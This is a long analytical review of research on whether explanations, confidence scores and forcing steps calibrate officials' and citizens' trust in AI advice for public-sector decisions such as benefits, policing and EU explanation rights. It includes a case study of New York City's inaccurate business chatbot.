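Officers' trust was about 0.38 points higher when the advice fitted their professional judgement (p = 0.003). Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. Officers rated explained advice as more detailed, so they did notice the explanations.

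The explanations gave officers little help in judging whether a recommendation was right, because the AI could offer a plausible reason for either choice. In the robbery scenario, it could recommend a place near the motorway because "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway", which officers already believed. It could also recommend the other place because going there would stop the suspects from escaping into the next town.

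Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27% higher odds of following the advice (p = 0.045). But the researchers tested the effect of explanations on trust ratings, not on where officers chose to go. The scenarios also had no right answer, so the study can't show whether officers relied on the AI too much or too little.

Selten and colleagues argue that officers who compare advice with their own judgement can correct a faulty system. That is true only where their judgement is better than the system's. A caseworker who suspects self-employed people of hiding income will trust a wrong recommendation to refuse a self-employed plasterer's claim and distrust a correct recommendation to pay it. The researchers make the same point about policing, arguing that officers won't correct errors that match their own biases and may resist a fairer system because its advice contradicts their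 beliefs.

### More trust without better decisions

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) measured both trust and decisions among 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public, who chose where to send a police patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked one of the possible crime hotspots on a map, saw which one the AI had picked, and made a final choice.

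Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw one as text, pictures or both. The explanations gave the AI's confidence, how much each factor had contributed to its choice, and a similar past case.

Retired officers who saw text and pictures together rated their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with an average of 41 for the other officers. The paper calls this increase significant but reports no statistical test of it. There were only 12 officers across four conditions, so one or two unusually trusting people could have produced the difference. Members of the public trusted the AI about equally in all four conditions (p = 0.48).

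The researchers found no effect of explanations on how well either group used the AI's advice. They used four measures, including how often people followed correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. Members of the public still rated pictures, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation. An agency that asked its staff whether explanations were useful could get equally encouraging answers even if their decisions had not improved.

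Retired officers ended up choosing the right hotspot in about four of the eight rounds, and members of the public in about three. The notes pointed to the right one in five rounds, so both groups would have done better by following the notes alone. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

These results come from a harsh test of explanations. Nobody can know where crime would have happened, so Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance which hotspot counted as correct. They also rated the AI as more or less trustworthy in each round. It was right in two of the four rounds with the higher rating and two of the four with the lower one, so even someone who judged its general ability perfectly would not have known when to follow it.

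### Why agreeing more can raise scores

Explanations can raise accuracy without helping anyone recognise a mistake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, shows this in a study of 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Three motor-trade experts had supplied the correct answers.

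Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by two to four percentage points, because people accepted correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without explanations). They also accepted incorrect advice more often, by 2.3 points, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

Suppose an explanation makes people follow both correct and incorrect advice more often by the same amount, *d*. If there are two options and the system's accuracy is *a*, the change in the share of correct decisions is:

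a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d

Following ten percentage points more of a system's advice raises accuracy by five points if the system is right 75% of the time, by eight points if it is right 90% of the time, and not at all if it is right half the time. With flags like HMRC's in Northern Ireland, which were right about 10% of the time, the same increase would lower accuracy by eight points.

In the car experiment, explanations raised overall agreement by about 4.1 points. Under the formula, that alone would account for about two points of the average 2.9-point gain in accuracy. The remaining gain of roughly one point depends on the difference between the two rises, which is uncertain.

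Agreeing with the AI more often helped here because people were underusing its advice. The group with the most information, which saw explanations and separate assessments of the photographs and specifications, got 66.9% of its decisions right, but would have got 75% right by always following the AI. A benefits agency could be in a similar position, since the Los Angeles caseworkers also rejected much correct advice.

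An explanation can make officials more accurate overall without benefiting everyone. Suppose officials decide 10,000 claims with a system that is right on 9,000 of them, and a persuasive explanation makes the officials follow its advice ten percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Another 900 people then get the right decision and another 100 get the wrong one. If the system's errors fall mainly on self-employed people, the explanation makes decisions worse for them even though the agency's accuracy improves.

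The formula also assumes that agreement rises equally for correct and incorrect advice, which is unlikely for an official who is more accurate than the system. Suppose she is right on 90 claims in 100 and the system on 80, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26 claims, and she is right on 18 of these. If an explanation persuades her to accept the system's advice on a random selection of the 26, she will usually give up a correct answer, so a system that is right most of the time can still make her less accurate.

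### When two assessments agree

The car experiment tested another kind of information about the AI's reasoning. The researchers asked the same model to judge each price from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the judgement based on both, and half also saw the two separate ones.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall judgement was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. So agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be correct, but people treated it as if it did. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of incorrect advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference, and people rejected about 46% of incorrect advice either way.

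Both assessments came from one model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. Similarly, a benefits system might report that its income check and its fraud check both support refusing a claim. If both checks use the same faulty payment record, the second adds no support to the first, though a caseworker could easily think it does.

### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), investigated why an explanation might lead people to accept bad advice. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer and by how much.

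The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. They counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (a helpful switch) and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a harmful switch). (RAIR and RSR are rates based on the same kinds of case.) On average, people made 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones, so they ended with slightly fewer correct answers than they started with.

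After the task, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning seemed, which the researchers call perceived transparency. They also rated how competent the AI was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings were related to harmful switching:

| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switching | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
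| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through seeing the AI as responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches. This direct effect is what supporters of explanations would expect. But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switching. Together, these two indirect effects outweighed the direct benefit.

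A shift in responsibility would be a serious problem in government, because a caseworker who thinks the system shares responsibility for a refusal has less reason to check it. The Kentucky bail study found signs that protection from blame influences judges' decisions. An explanation might give officials some of the same protection by providing a reason to put in the file.

The evidence for these routes is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI clear, trustworthy or responsible. Participants rated the AI after the task, so someone who had often followed it might have rated it as competent in order to make sense of her choices. The direct benefit also appears only after statistical adjustment. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI clearer made harmful switches slightly more often.

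Simply receiving explanations made little difference. Its correlations with harmful switching (0.105) and helpful switching (0.039) were not distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200. Explanations made the AI seem only modestly clearer.

Perceived transparency had almost the same total effect on harmful switches (0.173) as on helpful ones (0.174), although Matschak and colleagues emphasise that the routes through trust and responsibility were statistically significant only for harmful switches. The simplest reading is that people who found the AI clear were more willing to change their answers to match it, whether it was right or wrong.

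### Do explanations calibrate trust at all?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a February 2026 position paper with more than 40 authors (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), concludes that explanations have failed at this task. It considers explanations that developers add to complex models after building them, usually by approximating what the model does. The paper cites studies in which explanations of language models' answers led people to rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. It also cites evidence that people trusted genuine explanations about as much as placebos that contained no useful information.

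They think better design alone would not solve the problem, because a large model's calculations are so complex that few users could understand a faithful account of them. A simpler account leaves out or misstates much of what the model did, and may make users wrongly believe they understand it. They add that simpler accounts tend to be least accurate on borderline cases, where users most need help.

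This is a strong objection to treating an explanation as a description of the model, but it matters less when an official can use the explanation to check the answer against the case file and the law.

Some of the paper's evidence also concerns whether explanations raise trust rather than whether they calibrate it. For example, Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which detailed explanations lowered trust by alerting users to a system's limits. As they acknowledge, that may be a success if the explanation shows people when not to trust the system. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI with explanations. This suggests that the explanations didn't protect the clinicians from the bias, but not that the explanations caused the errors.

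The paper proposes replacing explanations with certification by experts, who would first test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. It compares such systems to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification would help an agency decide whether to buy a system but wouldn't help a caseworker spot the system's mistakes.

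The best reply to the critique is that many of the disappointing experiments used explanations nobody could check. There is no rule for how much a car's mileage should affect its price, or how much last month's weather should affect a patrol. Results were better where people could check the explanations, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest mazes and the five successful tasks in Fok and Weld's review. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* mentions another experiment in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular.

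The immigration experiment also fits this reply, because participants could compare the visible rules with the law. It doesn't contradict Afroogh and colleagues, since they exclude systems whose workings people can already understand. The reply and the critique are therefore largely compatible. Showing people the rules that produced an answer can help them find errors, but an approximate account of a complex prediction probably won't.

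Differences between the people and tasks in these experiments also make the results hard to compare. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies and found many contradictory results. They attribute these to vague descriptions of tasks, studies without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. They also suggest that experts depend less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. If so, experiments on the public may overstate how much explanations help or harm trained officials.

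None of the five experiments in this section gave working officials cases with known answers and changed only the explanation. The police officers judged scenarios that had no right answer. The immigration cases had right answers, but students decided most of them, and the two tools differed in several ways. A benefits agency could run such a test on closed claims by giving all its caseworkers the same recommendations and showing the reasons to only half of them.

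Such a test would be most likely to favour explanations where the decision follows written rules. A fraud investigator would gain less from learning that a family's risk score is high because they returned three forms late. She can confirm the forms were late, but that doesn't tell her whether the family committed fraud.

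## What do explanations do for the citizens who receive them?

Officials can use explanations to check advice before they decide, but citizens usually receive explanations only with the decision. The agency may want citizens to accept the decision, know what to do next, or be able to challenge it.

Suppose the plasterer lives in an EU country where a single person can claim income support if he earns less than €1,200 a month. The agency refuses his claim because its system counted €1,450 for May. That figure includes €700 he had moved from his own savings account, so he earned only €750. The agency could explain the refusal in several ways:

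- "We assessed your claim using secure, up-to-date records and the same criteria we apply to everyone."
- "You can apply again if your income falls below €1,200 a month."
- "We counted €1,450 of income in May, including €700 you received on 12 May. The limit is €1,200. You can appeal until 3 July."

The statement about secure records may persuade the plasterer to accept the refusal, but it contains nothing he can check. The advice about applying again would help someone whose income really was too high. He might notice that he already earns less than €1,200, but he wouldn't know how the agency got a different figure, and he might reapply and be refused for the same reason. Only the itemised figures would show him the mistake.

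An agency that judges its refusal letters by how few people appeal could easily choose one that leads fewer wrongly refused people to appeal. Suppose it refuses 10,000 claims, 1,500 of them wrongly, and 10% of people appeal in both the wrongly and the rightly refused groups. It receives 1,000 appeals, of which 150 are justified. A reassuring letter that halves the appeal rate leaves 500 appeals, of which 75 are justified. An itemised letter might lead 40% of the wrongly refused to appeal but only 5% of the others. The agency would then receive 1,025 appeals, slightly more than before, but 600 would be justified.

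### Any explanation raised trust

Most research on explanations for citizens has measured acceptance. The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock version of it in two survey experiments with representative samples. Participants entered a report, received the tool's recommendation and decided whether to file the report with the police.

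In the experiment with 717 people, some participants received an explanation of the tool's procedure, some the reason for its recommendation, and some both. Every type of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. An earlier conference abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), describes the increase in trust as major and the differences between the types as limited. The other experiment, with 1,005 people, tested whether specific instructions for getting the outcome they wanted also helped. According to the abstract, the instructions had a "limited but real effect" on trust.

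Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may trust a recommendation more when they see the government trying to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an agency could gain about as much trust by sending the plasterer the reassuring letter as by sending the itemised one.

The experiments can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because the researchers varied the explanation but gave every participant the same recommendation. If the tool wrongly advises a victim of a fake web shop not to report it, a convincing explanation could make her give up. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to give some participants wrong recommendations and check whether explanations helped them notice the errors. Their research question, according to Utrecht University's project description, *ALGOPOL* (2021), was instead how the police can strengthen citizens' trust in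 the tool.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, found a similar effect in imagined cases of a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. People thought an automated decision was more trustworthy when it came with an explanation, and the explanation mattered more than whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm. However, explanations didn't raise trust among members of the public in Mehrotra and colleagues' predictive-policing experiment.

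### How misplaced trust harms citizens

Citizens who trust a system too much may accept a wrong refusal or act on a wrong answer, while those who trust it too little may avoid a service that would have helped them.

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both problems in interviews with ten people who had been rejected for SNAP food assistance at least once. The researchers built a chatbot from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and Indiana's benefits manual. Participants read a sample rejection letter, then asked the chatbot about it or about their own experiences.

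Five of the ten participants accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them, although both the chatbot and the interviewers had warned that it could be wrong. Others said they would look for an official website or call the SNAP office, though participants described waiting on the phone for hours.

The researchers call the five people's behaviour overtrust, but they didn't measure how accurate the chatbot was. If its answers were right, relying on it saved the five a long phone call. Ten people are also too few to estimate how common the behaviour is, and these ten were unusual, since the researchers recruited them on Reddit and nine had at least a bachelor's degree. The interviews are better evidence that a general warning doesn't make everyone check.

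Several participants expected AI to interpret the rules more harshly than a person would, and one thought it would be "more likely to deny people". Others expected it to be more neutral. One of them said a caseworker had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars in their file. Neither group had evidence about how accurate the chatbot or the caseworkers were. Some spoke as if the chatbot would decide their claims, when it only gave information. Someone who believes this might not ask it the question that would show she is eligible. Jo and colleagues cite an older study in which about half of the people eligible for food assistance thought they didn't qualify.

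Participants had also received poor explanations from the agency itself. Their refusal letters were so vague that some applied again without knowing what to correct. Participants couldn't check how the agency had calculated their benefits, and didn't always understand that they could challenge the amount.

### New York City's business chatbot

In September 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, built with Microsoft's cloud tools, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters at two news organisations tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and it couldn't give the correct minimum wage.

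A wrong answer from the chatbot can harm someone other than the person who trusts it. A landlord who believed the chatbot could face a penalty, but a tenant with a voucher would lose a home because of an answer she never saw. An explanation for the landlord would protect her only if it led him to discover the error, and he might have little reason to look for one.

After the reports, the city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. THE CITY (2024) quotes the new advice to "always double-check its information using the provided links". The links let an owner compare an answer with the city's own pages, but the warning applied equally to every answer, so it didn't help her decide which ones to check. The Markup (2024) reported that the official whose department had commissioned the chatbot had said government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

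The chatbot still had problems nearly two years later. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that when auditors asked about business waste disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. It also failed to answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". People who speak English as a second language could easily have missed out on help because of how they worded a question.

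The city's technology office maintained that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had counted only recorded pairs of questions and answers. Using all the questions people asked, they calculated weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Users rated the chatbot on only 70 of more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the city put the figure at about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied.

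Neither percentage is a good measure of how often the chatbot misled people. Users who leave a rating may be unusually annoyed, so 71% is probably too high for users as a whole. But an owner may be satisfied with a clear answer that wrongly tells her she can keep part of her staff's tips. Ratings will reveal refusals to answer much more reliably than convincing mistakes.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. The Markup reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone, although city agencies were still using other AI tools.

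### What surveys of public trust measure

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested whether agencies' use of AI makes the public trust them less. The 1,198 participants, all in the United Kingdom, each read descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions involved only human officials or simple software. Others described the benefits of AI, and some of these added one of three risks: that the government could no longer manage without the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could understand how it made them.

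The researchers measured trust with two statements about government in general: that it always acts in its citizens' best interests, and that it makes "quick and good decisions". Average trust was 3.21 out of 7 when participants read about human officials and 3.71 when they read only about AI's benefits. When they also read about any of the risks, trust was lower than with human officials. People felt less in control with AI even when they read only about its benefits. The average score for loss of control was 4.14 with human officials, about 4.5 with AI's benefits alone, and about 5.4 with any of the risks added.

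The increase in trust may have come as much from the speed described as from the use of AI. In the human version, tedious work led to delays and mistakes, while the AI version described fast processing and lower costs. One of the two statements used to measure trust was about quick decisions. A fairer comparison would have included a human office that was equally fast.

The fall in trust may have been a sensible response to a serious fault. In the tax version where people could not effectively challenge decisions, officials approved most of the AI's decisions without review. Objections went back to the AI first, and a taxpayer had to go to court to get a person to look at the case. An agency that wanted only acceptance would do better to describe the benefits and leave out the fault, but people would then trust it for the wrong reasons. Wuttke and colleagues recommend being open about such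 risks and how the government is dealing with them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked a different question in its latest trust survey. People rated how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies would achieve six outcomes if they used AI in the future. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident. These are the averages across its member countries:

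| Outcome | Share of people confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

About 35% of people were not confident in any of the six, and 22% were confident in five or six. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, which is reasonable when the question covers every future use of AI by every agency. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust were not always more optimistic.

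The survey measures expectations about government, since its six outcomes don't include correct decisions. Those expectations can only be judged too high or too low for a particular system. Someone confident in none of the outcomes would have been right about Michigan's fraud system but might miss out on a reliable service. The survey also didn't cover whether people would avoid a service because it used AI, which an agency would need to know to estimate how many people were missing out.

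### The right to an explanation in the EU

The AI Act is one of two EU laws that give people a right to an explanation that could help them challenge a decision. Article 86 of the Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing claims for public benefits and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. The right applies even if an official makes the final decision, although other laws can restrict it.

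When people can start using this right is open to argument. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act kept the general application date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only certain obligations and types of system. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an agency could argue that Article 86 covers no such systems until December 2027. A claimant could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right.

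The older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. People subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a score can count as such a decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. A benefits office that nearly always follows its system might therefore be covered, even if a caseworker signs each refusal.

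In its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court explained what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she might not be able to pay. The credit-scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, resisted giving her a fuller explanation, partly because it said this would reveal trade secrets.

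The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The court treated the right to an explanation as a means of contesting the decision, so the explanation it required is closer to the itemised letter than to the reassuring one.

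The words "actually applied" also matter for explanations written by language models, because a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how the system reached its result would seem to fall short of this standard. But the plasterer would find it as hard as an official would to tell whether the explanation was faithful.

### Would the required content reveal an error?

Under Article 86, the agency might tell the plasterer: "An AI system estimated your income. An official considered the estimate and refused your claim because you were over the limit." This explanation describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it wouldn't help him find the €700. If courts decide that the main elements include the €1,450 estimate, he would at least know it was too high and could look for the difference in his bank statements.

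The GDPR would probably give him more, if it covers the decision. Following the court's suggestion, the agency could tell him that he would have qualified if his recorded income had been just over €250 lower. That would alert him to a mistake about his income, but not to its source. He can also ask for a copy of the personal data the agency holds about him, and in the bank record he would find the transfer of 12 May. The two answers would be enough to challenge the refusal, but he would have to know to ask for both and make the connection himself. The agency normally has a month to reply and can take up to three for a complex request, so the answer might arrive after his deadline to appeal. Printing the figures in the refusal letter would avoid the delay.

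Like the HMRC claimant who had cancelled her holiday, the plasterer can spot a false fact about himself. He is less likely to notice that the agency has used the wrong income limit or missed an exemption. A welfare adviser can check the rule if the letter cites it, but the plasterer has to find an adviser before the deadline.

Bias is much harder for him to find, because he would have to compare his claim with other people's, and neither law gives him a right to see their files.

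## What besides explanations can improve reliance?

The plasterer can't see other people's files, and his caseworker sees them one at a time, so some errors will get past both of them however well the agency explains its decisions. Besides improving explanations, an agency can change how closely officials look at the AI's advice, what they know about its accuracy, when they get extra help and the conditions they work in.

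### Making officials think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that gets a person to think about a case before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

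| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On a stricter measure that also counted the substitute, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three steps had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

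Overall accuracy hardly changed, which means the forcing steps must have cost people some correct answers when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy after correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%, while accuracy after incorrect advice rose by 19 points. If *a* is the system's accuracy, forcing therefore helps overall only when

19 · (1 − a) > 5 · a

or when the system is right less than about 79% of the time. This threshold is a rough calculation from one food task, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice. An agency with a very accurate system could easily make its decisions worse this way.

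People tended to dislike the designs that protected them best from wrong advice. On the stricter measure, the benefit was clear only for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a more hopeful view, that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate these designs more readily than consumers do.

An experiment closer to government was less encouraging about having people decide before they see the AI's assessment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants' guilt from witness statements. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and made the AI wrong about the last defendant. 66% of the people who judged him before seeing the AI's assessment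 were right, compared with 37% of those who judged him afterwards.

The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Now only 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% in the other group at the same step, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Only ten of the 74 had adopted the AI's verdict, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, so the wrong advice mostly made them less sure. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, deciding first again made no clear difference to people's answers after they saw wrong advice.

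The first judgement is therefore worth most if the agency keeps it. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the official decide, using the AI as a second opinion and having another person or a committee examine disagreements. That could be expensive. In the earlier example, the caseworker disagreed with the system on 50 of 100 claims, so a colleague would have to look at half her work.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice takes longer. In a radiology experiment, *Who Goes First?* (2022), it didn't lengthen the task. It made people less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. But in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people in a hurry worked significantly faster when they saw the advice first. A 30-second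 wait on each of 40 files would add 20 minutes to a caseworker's day.

An agency could also show only part of an explanation, so that the official has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar.

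### Telling officials how sure the system is

A confidence score is a system's estimate of how likely a particular output is to be correct. The scores are calibrated if, for example, the system is right on 80% of the claims where it reports 80% confidence. To be useful, they also have to tend to be higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. The system in the earlier example is right on 95% of salaried workers' claims and 70% of self-employed people's. If it handled equal numbers of each, it could report 82.5% confidence on every claim and be calibrated, but a caseworker would learn nothing about which claims to check.

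Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the harm from inaccurate confidence scores. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. By the study's measure, over-reliance was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. Advice from the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 12 points, while advice from each of the other two raised it by about seven. Only about a quarter of the people shown inaccurate scores noticed the problem.

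The researchers then told another 126 people whether the AI's scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three-quarters now recognised inaccurate scores, and over-reliance on the overconfident AI fell. But people also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not significantly improve. A caseworker who hears that a system's confidence scores are too high may likewise start to doubt sound recommendations.

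People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged, over 50 rounds, whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence score was the only clue, and people found out after every answer whether they were right. With an overconfident AI, people were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, people improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them had hardly learned the pattern by the end.

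Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + s · log(c / (1 − c))

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance the person gives it of being right. Her general trust is *b*, and *s* is how strongly she responds to the score. On average, people started with *b* = 0.60 and *s* = 0.69, so they treated a score of 50% as about 65%. After each result, they adjusted both numbers. For general trust the rule is:

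new b = b + α · (g − v)

where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is how fast the person learns. If *α* is 0.2 and the AI gets a 50% answer wrong, *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.47, and the person will treat the next 50% score as about 62%. An official who never finds out whether the advice was right has no value for *g*, so she can't learn this way. The task was also unusually easy to learn, because someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

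Accurate confidence scores help only if the official can act on a low one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence advice more often. Their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A caseworker who learns that the system is unsure about irregular earnings still needs the invoices and enough time to read them to make a better decision.

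Showing uncertainty in finer detail can make reliance worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing a language model's uncertainty about individual words or parts of words made people agree with it more, without making them better at detecting errors. People shown its uncertainty about relations within an answer clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, so the display seems to have replaced some of their own checking.

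Agencies can also tell staff how accurate the system is overall, but this may not be enough. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but got only 49.8% of answers right after seeing its predictions. If the AI performed as described, they would have done much better by always following it. Warnings may still help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with an AI's help and then without it, and those who had been warned were less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

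### Help that depends on the official's trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested whether extra help works better if people get it only when their trust in the AI is very low or very high. Srinivasan and Thomason had lay people answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses, with about 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each condition. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's advice, answered again, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

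When participants' trust in the AI was 4 or lower, the AI added reasons for its answer, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. This reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and the quality of the AI's confidence scores. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong, which reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36%. A 10-second pause when trust was high also helped, but a message that the AI was "thinking" when trust was low did not.

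The 38% figure is the best of several results and covers only low-trust moments when the person and the AI disagreed. It is a relative reduction in the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. In a test with a real language model, where the results are easier to interpret, under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%.

The pauses would take up only ten minutes of a caseworker's day, even if every one of 40 claims triggered a 15-second wait. A benefits office would find it much harder to supply the ratings and the correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI, but their estimates correlated with people's actual ratings at no more than 0.51. A tribunal may take months to determine the correct answers.

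Low or high trust may also be justified. A caseworker may rate a system 9 because it is nearly always right on the claims she handles, and showing her reasons to doubt it could lead her to reject good advice. One can also object to an agency choosing which reasons officials see based on how it wants them to respond. An official who has to answer for a decision should at least be able to ask for the others.

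### What the agency can change

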